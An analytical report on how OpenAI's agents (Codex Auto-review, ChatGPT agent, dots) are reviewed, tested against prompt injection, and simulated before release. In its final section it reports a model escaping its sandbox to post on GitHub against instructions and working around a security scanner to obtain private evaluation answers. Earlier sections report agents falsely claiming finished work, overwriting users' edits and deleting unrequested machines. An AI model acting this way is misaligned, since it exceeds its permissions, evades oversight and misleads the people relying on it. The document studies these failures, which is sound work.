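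OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, within days of Zenity's presentation. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI said it was building on what it had learned from Atlas, and listed multiple tabs, downloads, better navigation and support for logging in to accounts. These lessons are about making a browser agent useful, and some of the features also give a successful attacker access to more. OpenAI says that Atlas's protections now cover browsing in the newer ChatGPT app. Zenity could check this by repeating its attacks on the new app, first with the same instructions and then with new ones, to see whether the agent resists more than the old wording.

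## Approval fatigue and the move to automatic approval

An approval request protects nobody if the user approves it without reading it, as people often do when they get too many requests. Developers call this approval fatigue. Codex was especially likely to cause it because it had to ask before doing anything outside its sandbox, which included many routine network calls and short scripts.

### What Codex users did

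In April 2026, OpenAI staff reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) that some users had switched to Full Access, a mode in which the sandbox no longer blocks anything. Some wrote rules that let whole classes of commands run outside the sandbox. Others approved commands they didn't fully understand, because they lacked the expertise, were tired of reviewing, or both.

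A user can unknowingly write a rule that undoes the sandbox. Allowing every command that begins with "python" permits almost anything, because a Python script can delete files, send data to a stranger or start other programs. The rule looks cautious because it names a single program. OpenAI found that "a sizable minority" of users in its internal traffic had such a rule, even though people at an AI company presumably understood the risk better than most.

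OpenAI learned this from real use, and a short test before launch would probably not have revealed which rules people write after weeks of interruptions. OpenAI could have predicted the fatigue itself. It wrote in an article about links opened by agents that too many warnings "can train people to click through prompts without thinking". Real use also gave OpenAI examples of strict limits backfiring. OpenAI didn't say how many users did each of these things, so its account doesn't show how large the problem was.

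### How Auto-review works

OpenAI's answer was Auto-review, which it released in Codex in late April 2026. The main agent works in the same sandbox as before. When it needs to do something the sandbox blocks, such as editing a file outside the project, it requests approval, and a second Codex agent reviews the request in the user's place. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, states that this changes the reviewer without giving the main agent additional permissions.

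The reviewer receives the proposed action and a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and the results of its earlier actions, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It weighs the harm the action could cause against what the user asked for. For example, the reviewer may approve deleting an old database if the user explicitly asked Codex to do so, but should deny the deletion if Codex decided by itself that the database was in the way.

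After a denial, Codex gives the main agent the reviewer's reason and tells it not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. Codex also stops the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can authorise one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer examines it again. It can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial, whereas under manual approval the user made the final decision.

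OpenAI separated the two roles because it trains the main agent to finish tasks, which creates pressure to treat a request for approval as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. But the system also depends on how the main agent responds to a denial, since an agent that always gives up is not much use and one that keeps pursuing the forbidden result is dangerous. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this trade-off as balancing staying within scope against "avoiding laziness" when a task runs into difficulty. OpenAI now treats respect for Auto-review as a safety property of the main model, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers it under obeying restrictions.

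### Ten thousand actions

OpenAI published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from its internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

Under manual approval, the user would have faced all 720 requests. Hossain and colleagues found that people shown a short description of an action took a median of about 16 seconds to decide. At that speed, 720 requests would take more than three hours, while the three left under automatic approval would take less than a minute. The snapshot implies 240 times fewer interruptions, in line with OpenAI's overall estimate of roughly 200. OpenAI cautioned that the ratios depend on the type of work and the user's sandbox settings.

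OpenAI also reported an "effective approval rate" of 99.93% for all actions, which matches the seven denials in 10,000. Because this figure includes actions that never reached the reviewer, it measures how rarely Auto-review blocks an action, but not how accurate its decisions are.

### What a high approval rate can hide

To test whether Auto-review would be convenient enough, OpenAI ran it on a sample of requests that its own users had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them. To test safety, OpenAI relied largely on artificial cases, because its ordinary traffic contained too few dangerous ones.

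The approval rate is almost useless as a measure of safety. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Two reviewers with the same approval rate can also differ widely in how many dangerous requests they stop. If 100,000 requests include 100 dangerous ones and each reviewer denies 900 requests, both have an approval rate of 99.1%, even if one denies 90 of the dangerous requests and the other denies none of them.

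The rate is even harder to interpret because OpenAI tested the reviewer on requests that users had already approved, and OpenAI itself says users sometimes approve commands without understanding them. A denial may have blocked harmless work or caught a mistake the user had missed. OpenAI didn't publish how many denials were of each kind.

The artificial cases are more informative. One test covered overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorised to complete a task, for example by weakening a security setting. The reviewer denied 90.3% of these. In another test, it denied 99.3% of the actions caused by prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data.

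The 99.3% covers only those three categories. When OpenAI included other attacks, such as ones that deleted or altered data, recall fell to 90.2%. OpenAI said the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed, so some of the apparent misses may be disagreements about what counts as dangerous. Even so, 90% is a fairer summary of the injection results than 99%.

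OpenAI reported 96.1% recall on a further set of difficult cases, counting a run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any of its actions. This rule is generous because the rejection could come after the harmful step.

If the 90.3% recall held in real use, about one overeager action in ten would still get through. OpenAI chose GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting as the reviewer, and said more powerful models were better at identifying both risks and user intent. The reviewer could therefore improve as models do, although a stronger main agent may also take actions that are harder to judge.

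### OpenAI's warnings

Trębacz and colleagues warned that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. Human and automated testers had found cases in which someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command. OpenAI said it was fixing these cases but didn't expect any system of this kind to offer firm guarantees. Codex originally blocked internet access with a firm rule, whereas with Auto-review a model decides when to allow exceptions to the sandbox's limits.

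OpenAI warns that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its aims. It says this risk requires other methods, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's experience with Auto-review comes from an unusually well-protected workplace. According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), the company requires Codex to stay in the sandbox, blocks certain websites, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and staff can't override these requirements. It also logs what Codex did and why, and another AI agent examines suspicious events before the security team reviews them. A freelance programmer who turns on Auto-review gets the reviewer but probably has no security team. OpenAI wrote in April that growing internal use was making it more confident about wider availability, but a good record inside OpenAI is weaker evidence that Auto-review is safe on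 that programmer's computer.

### How well people review commands

Anthropic sells Claude Code, a rival to Codex, and has published much more than OpenAI about how people handle approval requests. It introduced an automatic reviewer called auto mode in March 2026 and announced in August that this would become the default on most individual and team plans. It therefore had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

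Claude Code users seem to have developed the same habits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules, like the ones OpenAI had found, covered every Python command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

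OpenAI advises users in its documentation to keep their rules narrow because broad ones can remove the boundary that Auto-review is meant to guard. Anthropic went further and made auto mode ignore the broadest rules, which protects even users who never read such advice.

Anthropic also says that users approved 97% of requests, up from the 93% it reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without looking, but the rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. Auto-review approves about 99%, and OpenAI doesn't take that as a sign of carelessness.

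An experiment by Anthropic provides much better evidence. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

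Anthropic reported that auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, so adding a tired person to the automatic reviewer would have stopped only six more.

The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes could not damage their own files, so they may have been less careful than usual. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw unsafe requests far more often and did much better, even with the plainest prompt. This fits the expectation that people pay less attention when danger is rare, although the studies also differed in other ways.

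| Who reviewed | What they reviewed | Dangerous actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with a short description (Hossain and colleagues) | 12 requests, half of them unsafe | 45% |
| Paid testers (Anthropic) | One dangerous command during a session | 13.6% |
| Claude Code's auto mode (Anthropic) | The same commands | 89% |
| Claude Code's auto mode (Anthropic) | 52 real overeager actions | 83% |
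| Codex's Auto-review (OpenAI) | Artificial overeager actions | 90.3% |

Anthropic's 52 real actions, collected from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later, are a useful check on OpenAI's artificial ones. Auto mode missed 17% of them, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Auto-review also has to judge consent, so OpenAI's 90.3% figure may overstate its performance in real work.

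Anthropic's evidence from everyday use is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. The safety system may also have flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would lower auto mode's percentage without making it safer.

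### An outside test of Auto-review

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on both companies' products. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 137 of 720 attacks (19.03%) succeeded in Full Access mode, compared with 42 of 720 (5.83%) in Auto-review mode. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

The sandbox and reviewer together therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This is a substantial benefit, but much less than OpenAI's 99.3%, a rate that would have let through only about one of the 137 successful attacks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI tested the reviewer on actions placed in front of it, while Trajectory Labs tested the whole agent, and some harmful actions may never have led to a review.

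The test provides only limited evidence about the products people use. Trajectory Labs used its own software to connect both agents to a browser, so the test left out the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's browser extensions. The results also apply to Codex as it was in mid-July, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. OpenAI could show whether that version does better by having Trajectory Labs repeat the test.

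Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, is a good model for such a repeat. Apollo shared some successful attacks on auto mode, and Anthropic used them to improve its reviewer. Apollo then tested the new reviewer on attacks it had kept secret. The new reviewer caught about half of the secret attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Because Anthropic had never seen these attacks, the gain is evidence that the reviewer improved beyond the examples Apollo had shared.

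### Approval rules for dots

Dots raise the same problem outside programming, since they work on email, calendars and shopping while the user is doing something else. OpenAI gave them "built-in rules for when to act independently and when to ask for approval", according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. Users can add Custom Rules, which make a dot ask more or less often. Mint's *OpenAI’s Dots can act on your behalf* reports that changing a password or permanently deleting data requires the user's explicit consent. OpenAI also describes a separate check before dots act.

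Asking for approval can work well, as when a tester's dot noticed that they had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The dot prepared the invoice, asked the tester to approve it, and then sent it. The tester had one question to answer and knew better than any model whether the publication owed the money.

Custom Rules also carry the risk that OpenAI had seen in Codex. Someone who is tired of approving every reply may tell a dot to answer all routine emails, and only later discover that it treats more emails as routine than they expected. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends stricter wording, such as telling a dot that a budget is a spending limit rather than permission to buy, and that approving one message doesn't approve later ones. Anthropic's reviewer had trouble with similar questions of consent. Clear rules should help, but users have to anticipate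 the misunderstandings.

The spending rule matters because dots can also pay with cards saved on shopping sites, as Operator did when it bought the eggs. OpenAI requires approval for these purchases, but the fingerprint or face scan applies to ChatGPT Wallet.

OpenAI's tests found some weaknesses in dots before launch. When a dot's authority changed during a series of tasks, it sometimes exceeded what it was allowed to do. Mint reports that OpenAI rated these violations as moderate and found no severe breaches or data theft in that test. Testers acting as attackers also found that the way dots ask for confirmation could be improved. OpenAI released dots to paying users while it still saw problems with these confirmation requests, which matter more when nobody is watching the dot work.

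### A better safeguard or a lost one?

OpenAI had offered human checks as a reason to trust its early agents. Its guidance on prompt injection listed ChatGPT agent's pause before a purchase among the ways it gives users control. If OpenAI released agents partly because a person would approve their riskier steps, handing those approvals to a model removes part of the original case for release. A failure can also affect more people, because one programmer's careless approval mainly affects that programmer's work, while an attacker who finds a flaw in a shared reviewer can use it against many users. By late September 2026, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 35 million weekly users.

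User confirmations were probably never as effective as OpenAI implied when it credited them with removing about 90% of the risk from Operator's mistakes. For routine requests, Auto-review is very likely better than a user who has already seen fifty of them that day, and much better than Full Access. It may be worse than an expert who reads every command. Anthropic says switching to its own reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

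Developers can save people's attention for plans and high-stakes actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, and it comes before the work starts. A user who sees three requests in 10,000 actions could easily handle ten more if they concerned payments, deletions or live systems. OpenAI already does some of this in Codex, where requests to control an app on the user's computer still go to the user rather than to Auto-review.

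Automatic approval could also weaken iterative deployment by reducing the evidence OpenAI gets about what people want its agents to do. The company used manual approval decisions from March 2026 to test Auto-review, but it will collect fewer of them as Auto-review takes over. It monitors how often users override the reviewer, but users can only override denials. If the reviewer wrongly approves an action, no person judges it unless someone notices the damage. To find such errors, OpenAI could have people check a random sample of approved actions afterwards. A one percent sample would include about seven of the 713 approvals in its snapshot.

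## How observed failures became training and tests, and whether the next model kept the gains

Checking a sample of approved actions would show OpenAI which mistakes its agents make, but later users benefit only if the next model stops making them. OpenAI based both training and tests on two failures of its coding agents.

### False claims of finished work

In early testing, OpenAI found that Codex often claimed to have finished tasks that were extremely difficult or impossible. When asked to modify code that didn't exist, for example, it often reported success. A user who believed the report might deploy a program without the fix it needed.

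To correct this, OpenAI trained codex-1, the model behind the first version of Codex, in programming environments it had altered or invented. Some lacked files that the task required, and others contained a different project from the one the user asked about. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI penalised the model for results that didn't match its actions, and rewarded it for admitting that something was missing or uncertain. The agent correctly said it couldn't complete the task in 85% of artificial test cases, up from 15%.

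This is a large improvement, but it didn't come from iterative deployment, because OpenAI found the failure before releasing Codex. Anyone who gave the agent a few impossible tasks would probably have noticed it. The trained agent still failed 15% of the test cases, which seem to have been much like its training cases. The test also doesn't measure the opposite mistake of giving up on a task the agent could have done.

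OpenAI didn't show that later models kept the gain. Its system cards for the Codex models released in November and December 2025 don't include the test. OpenAI may have kept running it privately, but a programmer who moved from codex-1 to a newer model had no published figure for how often the new one made false claims.

### Agents that undid their users' work

A programmer may edit a file while an agent is working on the same project. OpenAI observed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across such edits. For instance, an agent that finds a change it didn't make might restore an earlier version of the file and erase the user's work. Ordinary requests can carry a similar risk. An agent asked to "clean the folder" might delete files that the user has no other copy of.

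OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the remedy. During training, a second model simulated a user who made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and OpenAI rewarded the agent for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI used the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line version for the model to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

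It's unclear whether customers ever lost work this way. In the cards for all three models, OpenAI wrote only that it had observed the behaviour during the models' "rollouts", a term for any run of a model at a task, including runs in training. OpenAI also mentioned "user-produced edits", which suggests real people were involved, but they could have been its own staff. This would be a clear success for iterative deployment if customer complaints led to the training, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish that they did.

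OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes. GPT-5-Codex scored 66% and GPT-5.1-Codex 70%. The first two models that OpenAI reported training with a simulated user scored only slightly higher, at 75% and 76%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). GPT-5.3-Codex scored 88%. thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomed the improvement but noted that the model still failed 12% of the time. The test creates conflicts on purpose, so ordinary users should encounter the problem much less often.

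The increase to 88% came when OpenAI added the instructions, so the training may explain only part of the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms that the company had tested and released earlier models with extra prompting to prevent overwriting. Developers who build on the same model with different instructions may not get the same protection.

A harder test suggests that the improvement was narrow. It requires the agent to undo its own changes after a long session while leaving the user's work alone. GPT-5.3-Codex had done much better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the standard test, but here it preserved the user's work in only 8% of cases, down from 18% for GPT-5.2-Codex, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). After OpenAI trained its agents on this kind of task, GPT-5.4 preserved the user's work in 53% of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports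 that GPT-5.5 was slightly better at preserving the user's work and much better at undoing its own changes.

| Model | Standard test: avoided destroying the user's changes | Long sessions: preserved the user's work | Long sessions: undid its own changes perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 66% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 75% | Not reported | Not reported |
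| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76% | 18% | 9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88% | 8% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86% | 53% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 57% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | Not reported | Not reported |

For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI trained the models to avoid overwriting users' work without extra prompting to be cautious. The flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83%, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5 in the same card. OpenAI had reported 90% for GPT-5.5 in April. The five-point drop between models may be acceptable if the new one protects users' work without special instructions.

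OpenAI also reported how often each model finished the task correctly without overwriting the user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both did this 44% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore left the user's changes alone but failed the task in about 39% of cases. This second measure is useful because an agent that never touched a file would get a perfect score on the first.

Neither measure covers every way an agent can destroy work. In one example from OpenAI's simulation of how its staff would use GPT-5.6 Sol, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the agent couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped programs that were running and removed working copies of code. This involved no conflicting edit, so an agent could do the same and still score well on the overwriting test.

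### The same tests on three browser agents

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it published results from the same tests for both earlier versions of Operator, which made the generations easier to compare. The percentages below show how often each agent did the right thing.

| Test | Operator 4o, the original | Operator on o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation when it should have | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
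| Ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisted theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resisted theft of data it would first have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

Confirmation rates held steady across the three agents. OpenAI had reported 92% for the original Operator in January, compared with 90.8% here, so differences of about a point probably mean little. Resistance to irrelevant instructions clearly improved, with failures falling from 18% to 5%.

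ChatGPT agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator in the other three tests, although the two-point difference in the test involving data already in the conversation may be noise. Failures rose from 25% to 33% when an attacker tried to make the agent fetch private data, and from 2% to 11% when a user asked for a high-stakes financial task. Although ChatGPT agent was better at ignoring stray instructions, it resisted some of the most harmful ones less often. OpenAI built it partly to do research across many sources, so perhaps it was more likely to treat a request to open another site and collect information as normal work.

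OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases in each test, which makes the declines harder to judge. If each agent faced 100 attempts to steal data it had to fetch, a fall from 75% to 67% could easily be due to chance, but with 1,000 attempts it almost certainly wouldn't be. The fall in financial refusals, from 98% to 89%, would be unlikely to happen by chance even with 100 cases.

The comparison also leaves out much of what changed between the products. OpenAI tested the models' resistance to prompt injection without the monitors and other safeguards, so the finished ChatGPT agent may have been safer than Operator even where its model did worse. ChatGPT agent also had a terminal and connectors, but the prompt injection tests in the table used only its visual browser, so they did not cover attacks through those new routes. OpenAI did test the text browser, where the agent resisted 99.5% of attacks,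 but those attacks were synthetic and Operator had no text browser to compare.

### Which gains lasted into 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI changed how it teaches its agents to ask for confirmation. It had previously trained a single policy into the model, but it trained GPT-5.4 to follow a written policy supplied with its other instructions. OpenAI can now edit the policy when it discovers a problem, without retraining the model. It can also give the same policy to the next model, although the policy will only help if that model follows it.

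Asking users for confirmation has been the steadiest of the safeguards, though GPT-5.6 Sol did it slightly less often than GPT-5.4. On a new version of the test, GPT-5.4 asked every time before financial transactions and 94% of the time in general cases. Four months later, GPT-5.6 Sol asked 98% and 93% of the time, respectively.

Resistance to prompt injection in connectors was less steady. GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of the attacks in OpenAI's test and GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3%, so the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. When it published the GPT-5.4 results, OpenAI warned that it had drawn the test from the same data it used for training. That made the test fairly easy, and a high score on it didn't show resistance to new attacks.

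Comparing scores within one system card is safer than comparing them across cards. OpenAI reported a score of 78.1% for GPT-5.1 on the connector test in March, but 64.9% in April. It says that it takes comparison scores from the latest versions of older models and that they may vary slightly, but a 13-point drop is more than slight, and it is much larger than the loss between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

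### Replaying real conversations

By July 2025 OpenAI had also introduced Production Benchmarks, tests made of conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. They focus on cases where its existing models gave poor answers, so they can show whether a new model does better, but not how common a failure is, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases. They cover harmful content, such as harassment, but not actions such as deleting files.

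OpenAI began replaying ordinary conversations to estimate how often a new model will fail. It tried this with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, building on research it had recently published on its alignment blog. In June it released a much fuller study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues.

The method, called deployment simulation, starts with a random sample of real conversations with an older model. The researchers remove the older model's last reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. AI graders then check the new replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new kinds. If 20 out of 100,000 replies contain a certain failure, the researchers forecast that the released model will produce the same failure at that rate. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model to test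 the forecast.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real results, although they had updated their software after the model's release. Across all the models they studied, a typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or about 7.

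The method predicted the direction of large changes well. Among failures that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, it was right in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts were right in seven. The method did less well against the simple assumption that the new model would fail exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the method's predictions were more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but had no overall advantage on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

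Simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed a lot. OpenAI reasonably argues that these failures are the most important to predict. But before release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change a lot, so it has to decide whether a surprising forecast is a real warning or a fault in the simulation.

The largest forecasting error involved calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator but behaved as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Someone relying on the forecast would have thought that a known failure had almost disappeared.

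Williams and colleagues trace this error mainly to differences between their simulation and the live product. They estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 in a perfect copy of the product. They found that their audit would have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release if OpenAI had been using it then. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in those conversations, so the result doesn't show that the audit would catch a rarer kind.

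Replay is also harder for models to recognise as a test than artificial tests are. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI's tests for false completion claims and overwritten edits used artificial situations, so they may have this weakness too.

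Deployment simulation is a better example of iterative deployment than the training of codex-1, because it requires a released model. OpenAI can use people's conversations with one model to test the next in realistic situations before anyone depends on it. However, the researchers caution that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. For instance, if a conversation took place when ChatGPT couldn't yet make purchases, OpenAI could learn little from it about how ChatGPT handles a checkout.

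### Simulating a coding agent

The main study excluded Codex, Enterprise accounts, and developers using OpenAI's API, so it left out much of the work people give to agents. An agent's session is also harder to replay than a chat because it may involve hundreds of tool calls, and the result of each can depend on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the researchers wanted to predict.

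Williams and colleagues addressed this by having another model simulate the tools' results. They used about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. When the agent ran a command, the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of earlier tool results. It could also run some commands on the copied code and read from network services without changing anything.

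To test whether the simulated sessions were realistic, researchers showed a separate AI judge one real and one simulated session and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all the extra information, about the rate expected from guessing.

When the researchers replayed the sessions with GPT-5.4, the model that had produced them, it misbehaved about as often as it had the first time. They then replayed them with GPT-5.5, which was still unreleased, and OpenAI reports that it was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. In July, OpenAI found in separate tests that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, for instance by taking actions the user hadn't requested, although it said this remained rare.

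OpenAI measured a decline in two successive generations of coding agents and released both. This may have been reasonable, since a rare failure can be acceptable if other safeguards catch it or the harm is small. But a test makes the next model safer only if the developer acts on bad results. This also applies to the tests OpenAI later built from its 2026 incidents.

Even a perfectly realistic simulation can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in a million sessions has about an 11% chance of appearing in 120,000 sessions. If each of the 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work gave an agent just one task a week, the same failure would happen about 35 times a week. OpenAI still needs people to search deliberately for rare but serious failures.

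As with Auto-review, OpenAI's staff don't fully represent its customers. A failure that depends on a beginner's vague request might rarely appear in the staff's work.

### What outsiders can check

People outside OpenAI can't repeat these studies because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments, safety organisations and independent researchers also need ways to evaluate how models behave in realistic conditions. One partial substitute is WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share.

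Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly identified which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Outsiders could therefore get a rough idea of which chatbot failures are common. The researchers say the approach must be tested separately on agents before anyone assumes it works for them, and WildChat contains no record of an agent working through someone's files or accounts.

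Outsiders also depend on OpenAI to report whether its forecasts come true. The company published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but in July it said it couldn't fairly check them because it had changed its simulation software too much. OpenAI said it would make such checks a priority for future system cards. Keeping a copy of the old software, or rerunning the earlier forecast with the new version, might have made a fair check possible.

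OpenAI's system cards for Operator, Codex and ChatGPT agent give test scores for these agent failures but no rates from customers' use. OpenAI reported that codex-1 correctly admitted failure in 85% of artificial cases, but not how often it falsely claimed success in real projects. OpenAI also reported how often its agents ignored hostile instructions in tests, but not how often they followed such instructions on customers' accounts.

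Test scores can't fill this gap because they don't show how often the difficult situation arises. Suppose an agent overwrites the user's work in 12% of sessions where edits conflict. If one session in ten has such a conflict, about 1,200 sessions in 100,000 would end with lost work. If only one in 1,000 does, about 12 would.

Failure rates in real use are harder to measure for agents than for chatbots, since a grader may need to see the files or the website to tell whether something went wrong. But OpenAI has published such rates for ChatGPT, including for calculator hacking, and has examined its own staff's Codex sessions in detail. It could check a random sample of sessions from customers who allow this and publish how many involved the agent destroying work or falsely claiming to have finished. Repeating the count for each new model, with the same graders, would show whether gains on tests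 also appeared in real use.

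## What more persistent models did inside OpenAI in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI described several serious failures that happened inside the company while staff were using, testing or training models. As far as is publicly known, none began with a customer using an agent product, which limits what product releases could have taught OpenAI about them. OpenAI hasn't published how often its agents fail on customers' accounts.

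### A model that kept trying

The long-running model that posted its results on GitHub against instructions had also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known open problem in geometry. OpenAI wrote on 20 July 2026 that previous models would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox. In the test that led to the GitHub post, earlier models had given up on posting there, but the new model often kept looking for a way out of its sandbox.

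A sandbox can therefore seem safer than it is. If a hole takes an hour to find, a model that stops after ten minutes will never escape through it, and the developer may take the lack of escapes as evidence that the sandbox works.

OpenAI described a second failure by the same model. While working on a problem, it found that other systems had submitted successful answers privately, and it tried to get them from the system that ran the evaluation. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it worked around the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that checks one action at a time could miss the purpose of the sequence. Hossain and colleagues had found a similar weakness in confirmation prompts. But the model stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was avoiding the scanner, so a monitor that read the whole session would have had ample evidence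 of the evasion.

While access was paused, OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, so it trained the model to remember them better. When the new monitor halts a session, the user decides whether the model may continue, so the protection depends on people taking the alarm seriously, as it did with Operator's monitor.

### The replay test

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the sessions that had gone wrong, but it published no figures, so the result is hard to judge. If the old safeguards had stopped 2 of 20 bad actions, new ones that stopped either 8 or 19 would be a considerable improvement, but those two results would justify very different decisions about access.

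Because OpenAI chose sessions that had already gone wrong, the new safeguards had plenty of room to improve on the old ones. In the replays, the model also didn't always try the same thing again, partly because OpenAI couldn't fully reconstruct the original conditions.

The misses that OpenAI judged low severity included a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using, and that had no effect only because it timed out. In another case, the model searched its user's other machines for a missing resource, and tried and failed to enter machines belonging to other employees. Little harm resulted, but the same actions could do more damage in the future.

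OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards conservative, then adjusted them to interrupt staff less often. It reported no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored access, but it didn't say how many interruptions were needless. It also didn't mention repeating the replay after the adjustments, so the replay results may come from stricter safeguards than staff now use.

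### The Hugging Face breach

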